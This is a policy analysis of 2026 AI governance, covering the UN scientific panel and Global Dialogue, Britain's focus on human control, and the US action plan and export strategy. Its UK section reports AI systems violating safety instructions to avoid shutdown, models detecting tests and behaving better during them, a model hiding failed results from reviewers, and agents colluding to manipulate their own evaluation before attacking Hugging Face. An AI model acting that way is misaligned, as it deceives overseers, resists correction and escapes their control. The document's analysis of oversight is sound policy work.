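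The Panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) covers seven areas: AI science and its likely course; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and management, governance and reliability.

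Its figures on the AI divide show that the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, China had 15 percent and the rest of the world had 10 percent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and those in all other countries together 13. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable models. The computing figures leave out undisclosed clusters, and the count of notable models does not measure their quality. Still, China's share of the models was about a third, more than double its share of the computing power, so computing power alone does not determine who can build AI.

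The Panel argues that the divide is about influence as well as access. It cites an estimate by the UN's trade and development agency that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may be able to use AI but have little control over its standards, its safeguards or how well it fits local needs.

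People speak more than 7,000 languages, for example, but developers train and optimise AI models for only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has mistranslated smallpox as syphilis and intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides. Access to such a tool may leave a clinic worse off.

Access to AI can fail to help people even when it works in their language. The Panel describes a mathematics experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. In practice exercises, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than those without AI, and students with a tutoring system that gave hints and guided steps did 127 percent better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutoring system reduced this harm. In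 India, AI helped to screen over 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, and it saved thousands of patients' sight because an existing care network could treat them. These cases support the Panel's view that countries need teachers, clinics and institutions as well as software, so capacity-building costs much more than providing cheap access to models.

The Panel addresses loss of control more directly than the New Delhi signatories did. It finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognise when researchers are testing them and could behave better during the test than afterwards, which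 makes testing, the usual way to check whether a model is safe, less reliable.

The Panel links this to the growing use of AI in AI research. In one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed human experts on those that take up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The Panel treats these results as a minimum because models have improved since. It adds that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 percent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to lead towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The Panel thinks this feedback loop would make loss of control more likely.

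Laboratory tests show that a system can behave in a certain way, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use, and the Panel does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The findings carry political weight mainly because the Panel that accepted them includes scientists from the United States, China, Russia, India and Iran. The Panel describes the text as a broad consensus, although no member has to endorse every point. Governments that disagree on most other questions of AI policy now have a common account of the control problem, from experts most of them voted to appoint.

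The Panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company ethics codes, and finds that people rarely measure whether they work. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can either act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. It does not tell governments what to do, and it recommends no treaty, law or pause.

Its members sometimes come close to prescribing policy, however. They write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a platform at the UN is "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. A reader could fairly call both policy advice. The rule against prescriptions protects the Panel from accusations of being political, but it is hard to describe a serious danger in detail without implying that someone should act on it.

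### Doubts about the Panel's independence

Guterres called the Panel "fully independent" when he introduced the report, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objects that neither the report nor the documents on the Panel's organisation explain how the Panel secures its independence from industry or states. The Secretary-General drew up the list of members, governments appointed them, and the Panel times its reports for a meeting of governments.

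Governments disagreed from the start about how independent the Panel should be from states. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the developing countries' bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the Panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments with few well-known AI scientists might worry that "independent" experts would come mostly from wealthy universities, while those with many have less need of a political channel.

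The dispute resurfaced over the Russian nominee's appointment. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained in the vote, objecting that the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank.

The rules partly address critics' doubts about the Panel's independence. The ITU points out that the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and an independent review. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and appointed members must keep doing so. The resolution doesn't require governments to approve the Panel's report, whereas they approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. But the resolution doesn't require the Panel to publish members' disclosures, and it doesn't say what should happen when a member has a conflict. Britain asked the members to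 publish their procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. Publishing these would answer the critics better than repeating that the Panel is independent.

Industry influence is harder to rule out. Some members have private-sector backgrounds, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, and it would be difficult to assess frontier AI without anyone who has worked on it. The Panel's report still criticizes companies, complaining that developers largely design their own safety evaluations and that government experts mostly see only the test data developers choose to share. But the Panel also relies partly on what developers disclose, because it reviews published research and cannot compel disclosure. Its account of AI-assisted hacking, for example, draws partly on publications by Anthropic, which built the model in question.

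Another criticism would apply even if the rules on conflicts of interest were perfect. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that decisions about what counts as an opportunity or a risk rest on political assumptions, even when the evidence is balanced. For example, when the Panel discusses how countries can attract private investment in computing, it assumes that they should want more of it. The criticism is sound, but it applies to any scientific assessment that governments commission. The best remedy is probably for the Panel to state such assumptions and record disagreements among its members, which its mandate already allows.

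### The case for a universal forum

The strongest argument for the UN process is legitimacy. AI systems affect people in every country, but most governments had no seat in the established discussions of the rules. If the estimate of 118 excluded countries covers the UN's 193 members, only 75 were taking part in those discussions, so at least 88 of the 163 countries in Geneva had been excluded. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity when other avenues for international cooperation are shrinking.

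Those governments also bring information that the main AI powers need. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse. A scam in East Africa, for instance, might use mobile payments and a local language in which the developer never tested its model. Local people are likely to notice such problems sooner than a safety team in California. Many governments also lack the staff to assess frontier models themselves, so a free, shared scientific assessment is useful to them even if the Dialogue produces no agreement.

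Slowness is the UN's most obvious weakness. Twenty-two months passed between the Global Digital Compact and the first Dialogue, a two-day meeting. The Panel cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, tasks would have become about 9 to 45 times as long over those 22 months. The Panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, according to United Nations (2026). Thematic briefs could help, since the Panel can issue them without waiting for the annual report.

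The complaint that the Dialogue is too abstract is also fair, but the abstraction follows from how governments designed it. UN officials argue that avoiding formal negotiation lets every country participate on an equal footing. That is plausible for a first meeting, because small delegations are at a disadvantage in long drafting sessions. But without formal negotiation, no government had to make concessions in Geneva, so it is difficult to know what they would accept.

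The most serious objection is that the UN has no power over developers, especially since the government with the most influence over them voted against the Panel. China supports the Panel but is also promoting a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. A majority of UN members could agree on every safety measure the Panel discusses without changing how any frontier company tests its models. The UN process could help those members coordinate what they buy and what they allow on their own markets, but so far it has included no request that they do so.

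The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a harder test than the first. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the co-chairs as the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, who took up the role in October 2026. Unlike their predecessors, they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when member states may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue.

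## The United Kingdom: keeping humans in control

The British government's main reason for governing AI is that people could lose control of the most capable systems. Britain started with the few countries and companies that build frontier AI, while the United Nations tried to include every state. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories thought this harm could come from people misusing a model or from a model not following human intentions. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and did not mention extinction.

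### What followed Bletchley

Six months later, at the Seoul summit, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would test for severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is probably the strongest promise to come out of the summits, since keeping it could mean abandoning a product. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it.

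The Bletchley governments also commissioned a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, under Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's Panel. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

Britain's most lasting contribution is a public laboratory, the AI Safety Institute. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it began with a 2023 Downing Street meeting, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak, who recalled that the pace surprised even them, announced the institute at Bletchley. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two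 reasons for testing AI inside government: companies' own safety research follows no common standard of quality, and some national security tests require secret knowledge that only governments have.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's staff have since found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. They also point out that the institute's main weakness is its lack of legal power to make a company share a model.

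### From safety to security, and back to control

In February 2025, days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the laboratory the AI Security Institute. He announced that it would work on serious risks such as cyberattacks, fraud, and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A month earlier the government had published an AI action plan centred on economic growth.

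Loss of control stayed in the institute's remit, although the new name suggested a narrower subject. Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. The reason officials gave for the work changed more than the remit did. The AI Security Institute opens its research agenda with AI's promise for growth, public services and living standards, then presents security risks as something to address so that people will trust and adopt the technology.

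Ministers used the same justification. In February 2026 an MP asked how adequate the risk modelling for frontier AI was. The AI minister replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the institute worked with security experts "to ensure AI technology delivers on its potential for UK growth". This reply suggests that the minister did not see control as the first priority.

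Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities with a harsher geopolitical environment. That month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. Around 700 of them then carried out a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

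In a letter that UK Parliament published in September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the AI minister whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after this incident, or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, went further and called for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

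Then, in late November, a cyberattack knocked services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives his core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He still wanted growth, but he now put control first.

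### The institute's letter

Burnham based his warning on a four-page letter from the institute's directors, which he asked them to publish that afternoon. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) argue that AI's capabilities may outgrow people's ability to control them, because AI already does much of the work of building AI and methods of overseeing it are falling behind.

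The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a companion text, uses "AI R&D automation" to mean companies handing over more and more research work to AI systems, which is already happening. Recursive self-improvement would be the full automation of that work, which nobody has reached. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

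Their evidence for the first premise comes mostly from the companies. ai-monitor reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete nearly half of multi-hour research tasks without help. At Anthropic, AI led 26 percent of research and development work under human supervision in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimates that, as a result, models are improving about twice as fast as before.

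The second premise has more varied support:

- **There is too much to read.** About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. Of every 100,000 transcripts that an automated monitor flags, people look at about 50.
- **Models can often tell when someone is testing them.** OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85 percent of the institute's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them.
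- **AI is an unreliable supervisor of AI.** When the institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19 percent of the known violations. When it could also see the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51 percent.
- **Reasoning is becoming harder to inspect.** New models increasingly solve complex tasks without writing out their intermediate steps.

The third result is the most troubling, because more information made the supervision worse. The supervisor may have accepted justifications in the other model's reasoning. The result weakens the usual answer to the problem of volume, which is to have AI systems do the checking. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute also found GPT-6.2 Astra hiding failed results from reviewers.

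From these two premises, the directors argued that as AI systems do more of the research, development could speed up while people become less able to monitor the systems doing it. According to the primer, each generation of models would also have more influence on the next. This implies that an unnoticed flaw could carry over, though the primer doesn't say so. The directors wrote that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and that they had found no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe.

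They concluded from this that capabilities "could" advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, but the conclusion, which Burnham read to MPs, begins "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". The primer adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up, for example because research might run short of chips for experiments however fast the agents write code.

The first premise is better supported than the second, because several measures from different organisations agree. The second depends heavily on tests of one model, and developers may find better methods of oversight, perhaps with AI's help. A lack of evidence that safety techniques will work also does not show that they will fail. Still, engineers must show that aircraft and reactors are safe before anyone uses them, and the directors found that AI developers cannot yet do this for the systems they are working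 towards.

The letter marks a rise in official concern since February, when experts in the International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control. The two assessments are compatible because the directors were describing where the current course could lead, not what today's models can do.

### Extinction, loss of control and cyberattack

British speeches tend to run three dangers together, although they differ in cause, evidence and remedy.

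| Danger | What happens | Evidence so far | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Advanced AI kills everyone | Arguments and forecasts, since nobody can observe it in advance | Preventing loss of control and the worst kinds of misuse; perhaps limits on development |
| Loss of control | People can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system | Laboratory tests, and incidents in which agents broke their limits for a time | Better alignment, monitoring and containment |
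| Cyberattack | People use AI to break into computer systems | Real attacks, and tests of what models can do | Stronger defences, fast reporting and limits on access to capable models |

Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack on the DWP suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not finished their work. If so, the attackers were using AI successfully, which is the opposite of losing control of it. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) notes that Burnham's warning about a tipping point came after this attack. Two days later, the AI minister advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". That is sensible advice about cyberattacks, but it would be of little use against an AI system that nobody could stop.

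Cyberattack has the firmest evidence of the three dangers. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. According to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete autonomously doubled every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving even faster.

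In the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models found a way into a simulated company network where the testers had not deliberately planted one. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what an attacker could do with an unprotected model. They don't show what the public versions would do or whether a model would attack anyone on its own initiative.

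The dangers overlap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack because their developer had failed to contain them. The institute's primer also gives a reason to link AI research to ordinary crime, since faster progress could bring dangerous cyber and biological capabilities before anyone has measured them or developed protections. Good cyber defences would help against both criminals and runaway agents, but they would not help a developer determine whether its next model was trustworthy.

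Extinction is the least prominent of the three in the government's proposals. The conclusion that Burnham read out refers to "potentially significant consequences for harm", and his proposals do not mention human extinction. Leaving it out is probably wise if he wants other governments to join. Jones observed that the debate ranges from "the end of humanity" to accusations of marketing hype before companies go public. Someone who considers extinction far-fetched can still accept that a company should notice when hundreds of its agents attack another firm.

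### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, though its chances among the members are uncertain. It would have four guardrails:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
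3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. **AI for good.** The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on control is the most ambitious because, according to the institute's directors, nobody knows how to guarantee control. A strict reading would prevent companies from releasing any frontier model, while a loose one would require only an off switch and a monitoring system. Few governments would reject the principle, so the choice between these readings matters more.

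Transparency would be easier to put into practice. A duty to report incidents needs a definition of an incident, a deadline and someone to receive the report. But it would have limited value in a case like July's, when OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. Verification could fill that gap if the experts had access to a company's internal systems as well as its finished products. ai-monitor argues that rules that apply only once a model is released come too late, because companies use their most capable models internally for months before then.

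The AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. These should show which reading of the guardrails the government prefers. Britain is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute had already deepened its partnership with its Australian counterpart in May and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. This offer may be more useful than the compact's wording to governments without their own testers.

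At home, Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which is meant both to "unlock the opportunities" of the technology and to manage it safely. Ministers will therefore have to settle any conflict between those aims within the same committee. The latest Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in the previous spending review. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of the new money would go to each purpose, so it is hard to tell from the total how the government ranks loss of control against cyberattack.

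The legislation the government is advancing, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, deals with cyberattacks. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Ministers will also review whether the rules should cover government services, which would include the DWP. These duties fall on organisations that attackers might target or pass through, and none falls on an AI company for developing a dangerous model. Burnham has "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation.

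### Whether control crowds out other harms

Critics focused on AI's present harms complain that speculation about the future distracts from those harms. British policy gives some grounds for this complaint. The Bletchley signatories listed fairness, privacy and bias among the issues to address, but Kyle then excluded bias from the institute's work, and none of the four guardrails mentions discrimination or lost jobs. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

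The government responds that it is pursuing benefits and protection together. Burnham told MPs that the future was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist. He spoke of better healthcare and good jobs, and the guardrail on AI for good reflects these aims, though only vaguely. The money for schools, hospitals and councils is also a response to current attacks.

The complaint was stronger in 2023, when the case for worrying about control depended mainly on what future systems might do. Much of the institute's letter is about what models and companies did in 2026. Monitoring and incident reporting could also expose ordinary failures in the same systems. But none of this would do much for someone wrongly refused a loan by a biased system, or for a worker replaced by an AI agent. A government can work on both kinds of harm, but Britain's has so far proposed much less on bias and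 job loss than on control.

### International rules before a British bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won the election but, more than two years later, has not introduced the bill. The blogger oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that the promise made sense in 2024 but depended on hypothetical future capabilities, and that these now exist. His example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of unknown security flaws and led the Chancellor to tell banks to prepare for a major incident.

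On 30 November Burnham proposed an international compact but announced no British AI bill. There is a reasonable case for starting with international rules, because most frontier companies are American and might release their models elsewhere first if another country regulated them on its own. Common rules would reduce that risk and save companies from meeting different demands in each country. After Jones called for a treaty, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that Britain had the world's best-funded AI security institute and that it worked closely with industry. The spokesperson was defending the present system but did not explain what happens when a company refuses to take part.

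Companies may already have refused to let the institute test their models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. OpenAI was evidently cooperating again by the end of November, since the institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. But independent testing that companies can decline is a weak template for the verification Britain wants the G20 to adopt.

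A law requiring access would solve this problem for companies that want to operate in Britain, and could still leave the details to later international standards. But it might damage the informal relationships that give the institute early information. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

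Timing is another reason not to wait for the compact. If it has to come first, a British law could hardly take effect before 2028. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act, and judging by Anthropic's own figures, AI research can change a lot between February and August of one year.

The compact would place little burden on Britain by comparison, because American companies would have to do most of the work of complying with it. A domestic bill would risk the companies' goodwill, the institute's access and some of the investment ministers hope for. By delaying the bill, the government has so far protected all three, even while describing loss of control as the most urgent problem.

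## The United States: leadership through innovation and security

Britain's compact would apply mostly to American companies, whose government has different priorities. President Donald Trump's administration puts staying ahead of China first. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out this view and opens with Trump's statement that the country must maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

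The government's web page about the plan, *AI Action Plan*, justifies it on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. On this view, a country that comes second loses sales and also has to follow the winner's standards.

### The AI Action Plan

The plan, which the White House released in July 2025, has three pillars. The innovation pillar is based on the belief that private companies will win the race if officials stay out of their way. Agencies are to find and repeal rules that slow AI down, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send AI funding. The White House also wants to support open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because American ones could become global standards.

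The infrastructure pillar is as much about electricity as computing. The White House argues that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. It therefore wants faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, with exemptions from some environmental reviews and access to federal land.

Under the pillar on diplomacy and security, American companies are to export AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", while officials tighten controls on chip sales to adversaries. Diplomats are to counter Chinese influence in bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G20, and to resist what the White House calls burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct.

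The plan contains more on safety than its language of dominance suggests. The White House concedes that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposes research on interpretability (understanding how models work inside) and on controlling AI systems. It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In a proposal stricter than anything in the New Delhi Declaration, institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary compliance.

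The plan still justifies this work in terms of the AI race. It treats unpredictable models as a problem because they are hard to use in defence, and it values testing American models partly because the tests preview what adversaries will soon have. It does not list loss of control among the risks of frontier models. The White House also wanted the government's voluntary AI risk framework to drop its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, so the plan narrows what counts as safety even while funding safety work.

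In a national policy framework sent to Congress in March 2026, the White House (2026) applied the same ranking to legislation. It asked Congress to create no new federal regulator for AI and to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". States could keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but they could not regulate AI development or act contrary to the national strategy for "global AI dominance". Congress would have to pass these proposals for them to take effect, but they show that the administration put speed ahead of the states' freedom to protect their residents from risks that arise while companies are developing AI.

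### Exporting the American stack

On the day it released the plan, the administration also launched a programme to export the American AI "stack", from chips and data centres to models, applications and technical standards. Groups of companies propose complete packages to the Commerce Department. The department selects some, and bodies such as the Export-Import Bank then help arrange deals with foreign buyers that meet American security requirements. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, Trump's export order aims to get American technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide.

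Including governance models matters because a country that buys a data centre, a model and the standards for running them also accepts many decisions about how AI should work. The administration opposes rules from an international body but hopes to spread American rules through trade. In the plan, the White House calls failing to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would send buyers to America's rivals.

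The programme soon acquired a development side. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, American officials announced four additions, which the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes:

- New financing, including a fund at the World Bank, would help countries that cannot afford the technology.
- A National Champions Initiative would build foreign countries' own leading AI companies into the packages they buy.
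- A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help put AI to work in public services.
- An initiative on AI agents would develop standards for making them secure and compatible.

This is in effect capacity-building, and much of it responds to the needs that India and the UN identified. But the help goes to "import partners" who are adopting American products, so a health ministry that wanted to run a Chinese open-weight model would presumably have to get help elsewhere.

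### Kratsios on sovereignty

In two speeches, the White House's Michael Kratsios gave the administration's fullest explanation of why it prefers trade to global rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" (quoted in Axios, 2025). According to a United Nations transcript of the debate, he argued that broad overregulation stifles innovation and concentrates power in ways that make AI more useful for tyranny. He listed "so-called existential risk" among several ideological fixations that he said stand in the way of progress.

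In New Delhi five months later, Kratsios also told developing countries that rules built around speculative risks favour the companies that already dominate and cut poorer countries off from the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said could have brought abundance if people had not abandoned it for decades. He argued that governance should be "local" because it must serve the needs of particular people, and that joining an international scheme would be either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination.

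He then offered "real AI sovereignty", which he defined as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". "They build it; it's yours," he said of American companies. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* observes that he built his pitch around the audience's wish for sovereign AI instead of promoting the full American stack as a single package for everyone. His definition combines the two meanings of AI sovereignty. Rejecting global governance would leave each state free to write its own rules, and buying American infrastructure would let it run AI on systems inside its borders.

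Many governments doubt that a country can become independent by buying AI from a superpower. In the Security Council debate where Kratsios spoke, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of a "technological dependency syndrome" and of digital colonialism in Africa. Pakistan's defence minister feared new forms of dependency and said that AI must not become a tool of coercion or monopoly. Their objection would apply to the American offer because the owner of a data centre still needs replacement chips, software updates and access to new models. A buyer that gave up Chinese suppliers, or its own attempts to build AI, would depend on American suppliers instead.

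Kratsios replied that every country must depend on others, because the technology is too complex for any of them to build alone. He argued that countries that wait until they are self-sufficient will fall behind, and that they can adopt the best components now while developing their own companies. He denied that the United States wanted to lock customers in, and promised that they could adapt open models to local languages and keep sensitive data under their own control.

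The reply is convincing about self-sufficiency, which even India does not expect to achieve. Open-weight models also support it somewhat, because a country that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Washington decides. But the objectors worry about how a supplier's government might use its position, and the White House's AI Action Plan supports that concern. If allies sell adversaries what the United States withholds, the plan proposes using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Partners could still write their own AI rules, but they would have less freedom to choose their customers.

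### Coalitions on American terms

The United States rejects global governance but still works with other countries. In December 2025 the State Department used a non-binding declaration to launch Pax Silica, the supply-chain coalition that India later joined. It covers semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths (metals that electronics makers need). Ten partners, including Argentina, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026. According to Brookings, this brought the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than 12 other countries took part as affiliates.

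The June summit also produced a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which the United States and 34 other countries signed to support a pro-growth approach to AI. More than twice as many countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

The texts of these coalitions are voluntary, like the UN's, but the membership differs. The UN admits every state, including China, while Washington gathers countries it regards as like-minded. The AI Action Plan explicitly favors this approach, calling for controls among groups of willing countries so that the United States does not have to rely on treaty bodies alone. The coalitions also differ from the UN in subject matter, since Pax Silica concerns access to chips and minerals and the partnership concerns growth. Neither addresses how to test or control a dangerous model.

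Government funding for Pax Silica is modest. A July call for proposals listed three expected agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total, for a system to certify and track shipments of chips and minerals. The system begins with a pilot in Panama's ports. By comparison, Kratsios said in New Delhi that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Partners probably join more for a secure place in those companies' supply chains than for the government's money.

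The administration rejects global governance but has not left the UN process entirely. It voted against the UN's scientific panel in February, but in July it sent a White House adviser to the Geneva Dialogue, evidently seeing some value in being heard there. The adviser spoke about adoption, growth and liberty.

### The June order

By the spring of 2026, American officials had begun to worry about models built by American companies. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos led the White House to consider having a working group oversee tests of powerful models before release. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who saw this as recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate".

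The Trump administration kept a safety review of AI models but shortened it when it threatened to slow American companies. Trump called off the signing of an executive order planned for 21 May because he did not want to do anything that might "get in the way" of America's lead, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (Binary Breakaway, 2026). He signed a revised order privately on 2 June. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, reports that the revision cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

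The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the review should work:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
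3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models. CAISI had already announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, and had older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks these agreements when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. The order's main change was to put security agencies in charge and give the standards institute to which CAISI belongs only a consultative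 role.

Brookings notes that the order does not directly mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, warns that companies may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow and that 30 days may be too short. It also describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as defending against cyberattacks. The order selects models for review by their cyber capabilities, so a model that deceived its developers or could help to make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

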